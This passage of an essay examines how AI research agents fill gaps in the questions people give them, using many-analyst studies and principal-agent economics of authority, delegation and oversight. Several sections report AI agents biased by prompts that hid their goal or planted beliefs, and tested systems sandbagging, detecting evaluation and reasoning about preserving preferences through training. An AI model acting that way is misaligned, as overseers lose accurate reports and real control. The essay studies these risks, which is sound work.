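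The new protocol is also faster than its rivals by some measures, but not all. When half the requests changed the data, its average delay was 12.2% shorter than the best alternative's, but the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceeded was 13.8% longer. If someone had asked only for a "faster" protocol, they could not have used a proof checker to decide which measure mattered more.

### One dataset, many answers

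Most research has no proof checker, and people who analyse the same data often disagree about what it shows. In the best-known test, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams one dataset and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league.

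Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while people decided whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On five hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect. Some teams disagreed even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

The data still limited the possible answers. None of the football teams found a significant bias in the other direction, and nearly all the brain-imaging teams agreed on three of the hypotheses. But if only one team had done the work, its choices could easily have decided whether the answer was yes or no.

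AI agents disagree in much the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one large American investment fund. Each agent worked alone and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. The table shows how widely the middle half of their answers spread.

| What the agents estimated | Median change per year | Range of the middle half, in percentage points | Choice that explained most of the difference |
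| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices | −6.2% | 0.4 | Logarithms or plain values |
| Volatility | +3.1% | 0.5 | Logarithms or plain values |
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Which statistic to use, and whether to ignore its sign |
| Realised spread, what a dealer earns after prices move | +4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades |
| Price impact, how far a trade moves the price | −10.3% | 10.3 | Which measure to use |
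| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares |

The question about quoted spreads more or less determined its answer. When Gao and Xiao ran the same test with 35 agents from OpenAI, the median was again −6.2%. But the answer to the volume question depended on how agents measured volume. Those that used dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both findings can be right. For example, if a fund's trading goes from 100 shares at $200 each to 80 shares at $300 each, share volume falls by 20% and dollar volume rises by 20%.

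The measure an agent chose depended partly on its model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of statistic, and every agent running Claude Opus chose another. Someone who gives an agent a question therefore also influences the answer by picking the model, probably without knowing it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs of the same model with the same settings.

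Gao and Xiao also tried to make the agents agree. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of estimates, although 42% of the agents changed their measure. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied what they saw. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement after seeing the reports was therefore poor evidence that the agents had found the right method.

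The wording around a question can also affect its answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models, three datasets and five prompts. One prompt described the hypothesis as probably false. Another made finding support for it the agent's main goal and told the agent not to mention this in its report. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second prompt than with the first. The gap narrowed but remained after an AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

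Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They told some agents that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state and others that it weakens that support, then asked all of them to analyse the same survey rigorously. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views on immigration. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link, the gap was still about 40% as large as before.

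The two studies' results may differ because of how the agents worked. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent tried 100 models over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one to report. The groups barely differed in the first round but diverged after that. An agent that looks at results more often has more chances to prefer the ones it expected. Reviewers would have had trouble detecting this from the reports. Human experts read a sample of 40 analyses, and for 78% of the analyses, most of the experts found no major error.

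### Why instructions run out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts don't cover every situation, and perhaps never could, because the people who write them can't foresee everything and each extra clause takes time to write. Contracts work anyway because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A decorator who agrees to paint a room knows not to paint the windows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same incompleteness in the goals people give AI systems, and want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps as people do.

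The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis can be short because Mathlib already defines its terms, and people have agreed on the definitions. No such library specifies whether "trading volume" means dollars or shares, so the agents chose by habit. Among the Claude agents, 60 of 150 counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 OpenAI agents.

Some gaps appear only after the work has begun. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geography that reviews the literature, gathers data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. They note that the available data strongly affect which analyses are possible. Suppose a user wants to know whether heatwaves send more people to hospital in a city's poorest neighbourhoods, but the agent can find hospital records only for whole counties. It could stop, make up synthetic data, or study counties instead. Studying counties would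 produce a sensible paper on a different question, since a county can contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods.

NORA requires human approval at several points. The user approves the research idea before the agent gathers data, when no one knows exactly what data it will find. The agent also needs permission to use synthetic data. But if it switches from neighbourhoods to counties, the next approval it always needs is for the narrative report, after the analysis is finished. The user can still object then, if she notices that the question has changed.

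Substitutions like this are already common. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents rebuilt the analyses in 324 finance papers and replaced at least one data source in 77 of them. On average, those 77 papers held up about as well as comparable papers whose data wasn't replaced. So a substitution often does little harm, but someone has to judge whether the analysis still answers the question.

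### Can a better question close the gap?

A defender of question-setting could reply that people should ask better questions. That would work well for trading volume but less well for realised spreads. The middle half of all the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25 points. Changing "volume" to "number of shares traded" would therefore have removed almost all the disagreement. For realised spreads, a gap of between 1.3 and 3.3 points remained even among agents that weighted trades in the same way.

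Researchers can also pre-specify an analysis by writing down how they will do it before they see any results. Bertran and colleagues tested something similar by giving AI analysts the documented method of one team from the football study and letting them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original answer, so the written method had settled nearly every choice that affected the answer.

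A less complete specification does much less to determine the answer. Bertran and colleagues told every agent in their main experiment exactly which quantity to estimate, and the agents still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity in one version of their test and found similar gaps between agents with opposing beliefs. The football team's method worked because people had already done the analysis and knew which decisions to record.

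Nobody has a full list of those decisions for a new kind of study. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' choices into standard categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. Using AI can also add decisions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices researchers make when they run experiments on AI systems, such as the prompt, the model, the number of retries and how they extract answers from the output.

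The health agency's remedy for inductive risk is to state how bad each kind of error is, but that doesn't specify what the system should measure. Someone can say that a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed change without saying whether volume means dollars or shares.

The most ambitious version of the reply is to ask for the results under every reasonable method, called a multiverse analysis. AI has made this cheap. In their study of AI analysts, Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published papers, rate them, and run the main combinations, at a median cost of $56 per paper. In one case, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so a reader would know to think about that definition.

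But, as with Manski's ranges, somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. The agents proposed 1,857 options for the ten papers, and another AI agent rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers it rated the authors' own main choice invalid. The authors might well disagree, and the rating affects how robust their results appear. An agent also has to think of an option before anyone can rate it. All 150 agents in the trading study estimated trends with the same basic kind of regression, while 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a different approach. The instructions may have nudged the agents towards the regression, but a user who asked them for every reasonable method would probably not have learned of the alternative.

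A multiverse can also make sound results look weak. In the finance study, on average, only 25% of the analyses of a paper's claim kept both its direction and its statistical significance, although 68% kept the direction. This is partly because old data is hard to rebuild, and the agents reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. Gao and Xiao add that a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise or changes what the estimate measures, so they do not expect a good study to survive every analysis.

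Miao and colleagues suggest a less strict measure, the *m*-value, which is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. If 3 in 100 plausible analyses do, *m* is 0.03, and readers have reason to ask why the researchers chose that analysis. In the immigration study with human analysts, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. An *m*-value still depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, but it helps an official check whether her answer is typical or unusually extreme.

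People can therefore regain a good deal of control by asking better questions, especially when one or two choices cause most of the disagreement. In the finance study, a single choice decided the result for 16% of the claims. But people usually learn which choices matter by looking at several finished analyses, so they have to ask again.

### How a field could find out

Researchers can test whether questions in their own field determine their answers by giving a typical question, in its usual wording, to many analysts who work separately. The analysts should include several families of AI models and some human teams, and some prompts should suggest one answer while others suggest the opposite. The researchers would then compare the spread of results with the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, a spread of half a percentage point doesn't matter to someone who will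 act only on a change of five points.

If the answers differ too much, the person asking can find the choice that explains most of the difference, write that choice into the question, and run the test again. They can take control of any choice that brings the answers together this way. If the answers stay far apart after several rounds, the analyst is deciding a large part of the result.

Agreement among copies of one model would not be enough to show that a question determines its answer. The OpenAI agents gave similar answers on volume because nearly all of them counted shares, though the question didn't tell them to. Including shuffled data with nothing to find also helps, because if agents still reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions must come from something other than the data.

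The health agency could run this test before it relies on a shortlist. Suppose it submits the same request in 40 separate runs across several models, and each run returns its 50 best compounds. If 45 compounds appear on nearly every list, the wording of the request and the data determine most of the shortlist, and toxicologists can concentrate on the few that vary between lists. If only ten appear on nearly every list and the rest change with the model, the official who bought the system had more influence over the shortlist than the one who wrote the question.

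## Who decides when the delegate knows more?

When a question leaves gaps, whoever does the work fills them. Economists and political scientists have studied this for decades, because shareholders, ministers and voters all leave decisions to people who know more than they do. In their terms, a principal hands over a task and an agent takes it on. For AI, "delegate" is clearer than "agent", which already means a system that acts by itself.

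Delegation is easy if the principal and the delegate want the same thing, because the principal can accept whatever the delegate suggests. It is also easy if they know the same things, because the principal can spot any choice she dislikes. The health agency's official can't count on either, because her AI system has more information about the compounds than she does and its training may have given it slightly different priorities.

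### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board and themselves rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

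In their model, a principal and a delegate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. Both investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the delegate learns it with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

- The principal has learned the values. She picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her.
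- Only the delegate has learned them. He proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she would otherwise have to do nothing.
- Neither has learned them, and nothing happens.

The delegate's preferred option is worth α*B* to the principal on average. Here α, which is at most 1, measures congruence, or how far the choice that suits him also suits her. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. The delegate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

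Two officials might each have a delegate with an α of 0.6. One is an expert with a mediocre assistant. The other has an excellent AI system but only enough time to understand one decision in twenty.

| | *E* | *e* | Expected benefit | Delegate decides | Nothing happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert official, mediocre assistant | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.93*B* | 5% of the time | 5% of the time |
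| Busy official, excellent AI system | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.59*B* | 90% of the time | 5% of the time |

The two officials have the same formal authority, since each can overrule her delegate at any time, and each ends up with a project about 95% of the time. But the AI system makes about 90% of the busy official's decisions, and she gets much less of what she wants. An outsider who saw only the organisation chart and the number of projects would not see these differences.

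She has good reason to accept a proposal, since accepting brings her 0.6*B* on average and refusing brings her nothing. She also has less reason to investigate than she would with a worse delegate. In the model, the gain from investigating is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, which is 0.7*B* with the mediocre assistant and 0.43*B* with the AI system. The more capable system cuts that gain by almost 40%, even though its priorities are no closer to hers. Officials could lose most of their real authority by making sensible decisions about how to spend their time.

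If the system's priorities were closer to the busy official's, raising α to 0.95, her expected benefit would rise to about 0.91*B*, nearly as much as the expert's, but the system would still make 90% of the decisions. Whether she then had any control would depend on why α was high. The system might be tracking her reasons, so that it would propose a different project if her priorities changed, or its preferred project might just happen to suit her this year.

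Aghion and Tirole identify several factors that give a delegate more real authority while the principal keeps formal authority, and AI is likely to make three of them worse. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each one, and an official can commission far more work from AI systems than from people. When a decision is urgent, the principal makes only a cursory check. When several principals share a project's benefits, each gains less from investigating it, so they may all check less. An agency, a ministry and an ethics committee could each approve a shortlist, assuming the others had checked it properly.

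An uninformed principal can sometimes still protect herself. If some projects would harm her, she can refuse every proposal until the delegate shows that his is not one of them. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the principal can verify immediately and without effort. A proof in Lean comes close. A statement that a compound looks promising is soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, one division of a company honestly reports its conclusions to another but keeps the underlying observations to itself. The informed division gets its way regardless of who has formal authority. An AI system that returns a shortlist without the evidence behind it puts the official in much the same position as the uninformed division.

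The difference between formal and real authority also affects who should be blamed. Aghion and Tirole describe a view then gaining ground among legal specialists, that directors and parent companies should be more liable if they oversee fewer activities, because they have more real control over each. That seems fair, but it would make the expert official more liable than the busy one, so an official could avoid blame by taking on more projects than she could understand.

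### Restricting the delegate's choices

A principal who cannot judge each choice can still rule some choices out. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts that the economist Bengt Holmström analysed this approach in 1977. The principal fixes a range of permitted actions, called a delegation set, and the delegate may pick any action within it. Wood's operational constraints are a delegation set for a weapon.

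Suppose the agency needs a starting dose for a trial. The right dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 mg, and only the AI system can work it out. But the system favours a dose 30 mg above the right one, perhaps because its developer rewarded it for finding visible effects. On a scale where 100 mg is 1, the bias, *b*, is 0.3, and the loss from a wrong dose is the square of the error.

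If the system chooses freely, its choice is always 0.3 too high, and the loss is *b*², or 0.090. The official does slightly better by ignoring the system and always choosing 50 mg, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The best delegation set allows any dose up to 1 − *b*, which is 70 mg. The expected loss then has two parts:

- If the right dose is below 40 mg, the system gets the dose it favours and overshoots by 30 mg. This happens with probability 1 − 2*b*, or 0.4, and the loss is *b*², or 0.090.
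- If the right dose is above 40 mg, the system chooses 70 mg. The error can be anything from 30 mg too high to 30 mg too low, so the average loss is *b*²/3, or 0.030. This happens with probability 2*b*, or 0.6.

Together these come to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.054. The cap makes some doses too low, but it cuts the expected loss by 40% compared with complete freedom, even though the official still doesn't know the right dose.

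A more biased delegate should get a lower cap. At a bias of 50 mg, the best cap is 50 mg and the system's knowledge is of no use to the principal. In practice, the size of a system's bias may be unknown. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that one cap for every delegate can still be the best rule if the principal is sufficiently averse to large errors. But she has to know whether the bias is toward high or low doses, because a cap does nothing about doses that are too low.

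A limit also works only if someone can detect a breach. The official can read "70 mg" in the trial plan, so the system cannot exceed the cap unnoticed. But if the system also chooses the formulation, it could pick one that the body absorbs twice as well, and 70 mg would then act like 140 mg of the ordinary one. The agency would have to cap and measure the amount that reaches the blood. Limits on the system's methods are even harder to enforce. An official could tell it to run one analysis and report whatever it finds, but could not tell from the report whether it had run only one or had run a hundred and picked the best.

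Software can enforce some limits. *AESP* (2026) sets out a protocol for AI agents that conduct business for people, with eight fixed policy checks and a queue for human review. Under the scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), each agent has a responsible human owner, who grants it permission to act for a set period and can withdraw that permission early. These measures suit payments and database access, where a computer can recognise a breach, but they would not reveal that a system had interpreted a liver test unreasonably.

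A question can also serve as a delegation set. An official who asks "Which dose up to 70 mg should we start with?" has some real control, because the question rules out doses above 70 mg and she can recognise an answer that breaks that limit. She would not have this control if she asked "Which dose is best?", which rules out no doses.

### Keeping the decision and asking for advice

To stay in charge, the official might prefer to treat the system's answer as advice and choose the dose afterwards, rather than bind herself beforehand. But a biased adviser who knows how she will react has a reason to mislead her. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser will, in effect, report only a range that contains the truth.

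The reason is easiest to see with a smaller bias of 10 mg. If the official believed precise reports, the adviser would add 10 mg to each one. She would learn to subtract 10 mg, he would then add 20 mg, and soon neither could rely on a precise number. She can still rely on a rough report. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right dose is below or above 30 mg, and she responds with 15 mg or 65 mg, the middle of each range. When the right dose is exactly 30 mg, the adviser would like 40 mg, which is 25 mg away from both. He prefers 15 mg when the right dose is lower and 65 mg when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 30 mg, she learns nothing even from a rough report and might as well choose 50 mg.

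A neutral go-between can help by making the adviser's message less precise, sometimes at random. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works out the best result this can achieve if the official remains free to ignore the advice. For a bias *b* of up to 0.5, the expected loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3.

| Arrangement | Loss at a bias of 10 mg | Loss at 30 mg | Loss at 50 mg |
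| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official always chooses 50 mg | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Official takes advice, with the best go-between | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Delegate chooses freely | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Delegate chooses freely up to the best cap | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 10 mg, the official loses three times as much by taking advice as by letting the delegate decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) found more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed person rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict between their interests is large compared with her own uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so requiring a final human signature can do harm as well as good. This supports those who defend control in advance, because a limit the official sets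 beforehand and sticks to can serve her better than the freedom to decide at the end.

She can do better if she can verify what the delegate tells her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's kind of model with those in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second kind, silence is suspicious because a delegate with good news would show it. The agency could therefore ask for the liver, heart and kidney results for every compound and treat any missing result as a failure. This would give officials more control than asking which compounds are safe, provided they could confirm that the results were genuine.

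### One proposal at a time

A delegate can also gain power by deciding what the principal gets to vote on. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums on public spending. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever controls the proposal the agenda setter.

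Suppose the official wants to put 50 compounds into trials. If she rejects the AI system's list, the agency will trial the 20 compounds it had already approved. The system, which tends to include anything with a chance of success, would ideally put forward 90. If she cares only about how far the number is from 50, she will reject 90, because 20 is closer. But 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so she will accept 80. The threat of her veto has brought the number down from 90 to 80, yet she is no better off than if she had never asked for a list. If she could amend the list, she would cut it to 50.

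The system's power depends heavily on what happens if she refuses. If the fall-back is 40 compounds, she would accept at most 60, but if it is 10, she would accept the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off when officials may raise some taxes without their approval. Rejecting a proposal then leaves voters with a modest budget instead of none, so the agenda setter has less to threaten them with. For the same reason, the agency would gain from keeping an older screening method or a few toxicologists who could produce a decent list themselves. Even if the agency never used that list, having the alternative would make it easier to refuse a bad one from the system.

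Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter knows exactly what voters will accept. An AI system might not plan its proposals strategically, but it could still learn to propose as much as officials would accept if its developer trained it on which proposals they had approved in the past. Officials would approve a list of 80 but not one of 90, and training would favour the longest lists they approved.

A defender of question-setting could argue that whoever asks the question also has agenda power. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, controlling a group's agenda is apparently enough to control its decision. But an official who asks "Which compounds should we trial?" decides only what the vote will be about. The system decides which list she votes on, and that is the power Romer and Rosenthal describe. She takes some of it back if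 she asks for the best 50, because the system can then choose only which compounds to include, not how many.

Asking for several lists helps only if they differ in ways that matter to her. A system that offered lists of 78, 80 and 85 compounds would give her a choice but not much control. A right to amend the list is more useful, but only if she knows what to change. She can easily cut a list from 80 compounds to 50 if she can tell which 30 to drop. If she has to ask the system which ones to drop, it regains much of its influence.

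### Waiting for complaints

Legislatures face a similar problem with government agencies, which know far more about their work than any legislator does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute over how serious the problem is. Some scholars assume officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others think legislators keep enough control through oversight.

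*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely look for problems themselves, while in "fire alarm" oversight they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain and then investigate. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) says the US Congress has tended to favour fire alarms, and cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's explanation that routine monitoring takes time and effort but wins few votes.

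Oversight by complaint could be a good way to supervise AI research. Officials would not have to understand every result, because rival laboratories, doctors and patients would tell them about the bad ones. Science already works partly this way, since researchers often discover an error only when someone else tries to build on the work. Oversight by complaint also takes far less of busy officials' time.

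But a complaint requires someone who notices the harm and can connect it to its cause. Patients will notice the dangerous compounds, but not the good ones that the system wrongly rejected. Suppose the system approves 20 dangerous compounds and rejects 20 good ones, and complaints reveal 15 of the dangerous compounds and none of the wrongly rejected ones. The agency would think its system was too lenient and tighten the threshold, and the system would then reject even more good compounds.

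Patrols can correct this with modest effort. If the system rejects 950 of the 1,000 compounds and 5% of those rejections are mistakes, a random sample of 60 rejections has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. A toxicologist would then have to recognise it, so the agency still needs some expertise. But she would have to examine only 60 compounds, and the agency would learn about errors that no complaint could reveal.

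### How an AI system differs from an employee

These models describe people and organisations, and some of their lessons change when the delegate is an AI system. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, apply research on human organisations to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. But an AI system can still exploit loopholes in the goal its developer gave it. In controlled tests, some AI systems have also deliberately underperformed, detected that they were being evaluated, or reasoned about how to preserve their preferences through training.

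The official can correct a system's errors more easily if it does not adapt to the people who oversee it. If it overshoots by 30 mg whatever she does, she does not need a cap. She can test it on drugs whose right dose is known, measure the overshoot and subtract 30 mg from every answer, which would reduce her loss to zero. This would fail with a human adviser who wanted high doses as soon as he noticed the correction and began adding 60 mg. It would also fail with an AI system that behaved differently in tests, or one whose developer later trained it to get its doses accepted. Still, the agency can run the same system on hundreds of old cases before trusting it with a new one, which it could not do with an employee.

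Human and AI delegates also differ in their incentives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate. They conclude that a firm should give its managers more to supervise than they can comfortably handle, because overloaded managers interfere less and their subordinates show more initiative. Ball and Gao find that when a delegate must gather information at his own expense, the principal may do best to forbid the action the delegate would choose if he learned nothing, so that he cannot just guess. An AI system has no career or private expenses, and how hard it searches depends mainly on its training and computing budget. Officials can therefore check its work as closely as they have time for without discouraging it, which removes one of the main economic arguments for leaving a delegate alone.

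Sanctions are harder to apply. An employer can dismiss a dishonest employee, and a court can fine him, but neither threat does much to deter software. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegate put down a deposit before starting work and lose the money if it breaks the agreement. An AI agent's deposit would have to come from the company or person behind it. This could give them a reason to choose a reliable system, but only if someone could tell that the work was bad.

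Tomašev and colleagues also want AI agents to have reputations based on records that nobody can alter. They warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A person's record is also informative because she is much the same person a year later, but companies often replace their models, and a new version may have different habits under the same brand name.

Another difference is that many delegates may be copies of one model. If three independent toxicologists each miss one dangerous compound in ten, all three will miss the same compound only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one model could all miss the same compound as often as once in ten. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few models a cognitive monoculture and warn that it could make many systems fail together. Relying on copies would also weaken competition between proposals. Two rival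 suppliers seeking the official's approval would each have a reason to offer a list closer to 50 compounds than the other's, while two copies of one system would probably both offer 80.

AI agents can also pass work on to other AI agents, and the official may know nothing about most of them. If each hand-over had a 95% chance of preserving what she meant, her meaning would be preserved through five hand-overs only 77% of the time. Human organisations have this problem too, but a subordinate who finds an order strange may ask about it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents will carry out any request that does not trigger a safety rule, and so pass small misunderstandings down the chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. The second option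 would give the official more control, because liability would compensate her for a bad result without letting her prevent it.

Their framework also has a rule that people should delegate a task only if someone can precisely verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complex for that, the delegator should keep splitting it until each piece can be checked. This would work fairly well for much of the compound search, where the agency could check the toxicity model against known drugs and the dose calculations against other software. It would work less well for the year-long project on why the disease gets worse. Each experiment might be easy to verify, but that would not show whether they were the right experiments or whether the system had dropped a better explanation in March. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify and needs either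 a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. And if the AI system does the splitting, it also chooses most of the smaller questions.

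## Are people still choosing the questions?

The health agency may not have chosen even its main question. Suppose an official asks an AI system what the agency should work on next, and the system puts the year-long project on why the disease gets worse at the top of its list. She signs the request and is recorded as the person who set the question. The choice can pass to AI in this way without anyone deciding to hand it over, though defenders and critics of question-setting both tend to assume that people do the choosing.

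### When AI makes the suggestions

AI systems already suggest hypotheses that laboratories then test. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two systems that featured in Nature papers in May 2026. One is Co-Scientist, which uses a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models to generate ideas, criticise them and refine the best. It proposed existing medicines and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tested some of these on four leukaemia cell lines, and one compound, KIRA6, was very active against one line but less active against two others. In an earlier study of liver scarring, two of three drugs Co-Scientist recommended worked in laboratory-grown tissue.

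The researchers who used Co-Scientist set its objectives and decided which proposals to test. The other system, Robin, also analyses experimental results and uses them to generate new questions. For a disease that damages central vision, Robin proposed getting cells that support the retina to clear away more debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with one of the compounds. The results pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, and Robin later named two more candidate drugs. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work, but Robin generated several of the later questions.

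A person who picks a question from an AI system's list makes a real but limited choice. If a laboratory could reasonably pursue 1,000 questions and the system lists ten, the system has ruled out 990 before the person rules out nine. She is in much the same position as a voter when someone else chose the options on the ballot, unless she knows the field well enough to notice what is missing.

Seeing the list may also change what she comes up with on her own. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who got a 10 and 45% for those who got a 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

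Suggestions from AI seem to have a similar effect on creative work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from AI, which they were free to ignore. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were also more alike.

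Neither experiment involved scientists choosing what to study. Scientists know their subject and can take weeks to decide, so a suggestion might affect them less. It might also affect them for good reason, since an AI system that has processed far more papers than they have is a better guide than a wheel. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to interpret their results before consulting AI, and the same precaution would work for choosing questions. The official could write down five projects of her own before she looks at the system's list. If she then prefers one of the system's projects, she will know which of her own she gave up for it.

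### When AI becomes the better chooser

The official has less reason to stick to her own list if the system's choices usually turn out better. In one part of research, they already do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from coding skill, it had each model describe its experiments in words while another AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

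Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would need about 17. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

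A laboratory head with such a system would need a good reason to overrule it. Each time she insisted on her own experiment, she would probably spend more and get a worse result, and after a few months she might stop. She would lose the choice through a series of sensible decisions, like the busy official who rarely had time to investigate a good delegate's proposals.

The experts and models in TasteVal did not choose what to study. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed each problem in advance and supplied a score for how well a solution worked. They count the ability to pick interesting problems as part of research taste, but say they did not measure it. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research taste, calls the skill of deciding how to approach a given problem "choosing how to climb the mountain".

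The score seems to have helped the models a good deal. Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score. Still, real research rarely comes with a score, and deciding what counts as progress is a large part of framing a question.

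The models' solutions weren't very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of them with the existing literature, and none contained a major new component. The same was true of the experts' solutions. Most of the experts had combined known methods, as the better AI runs did, so people showed no advantage over AI in originality.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test of originality. They chose a training technique that human researchers had published but recent models had never seen, and asked the models to find a new technique that would match its gains. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

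### What it means for AI to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publicly report how much of their research AI does, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

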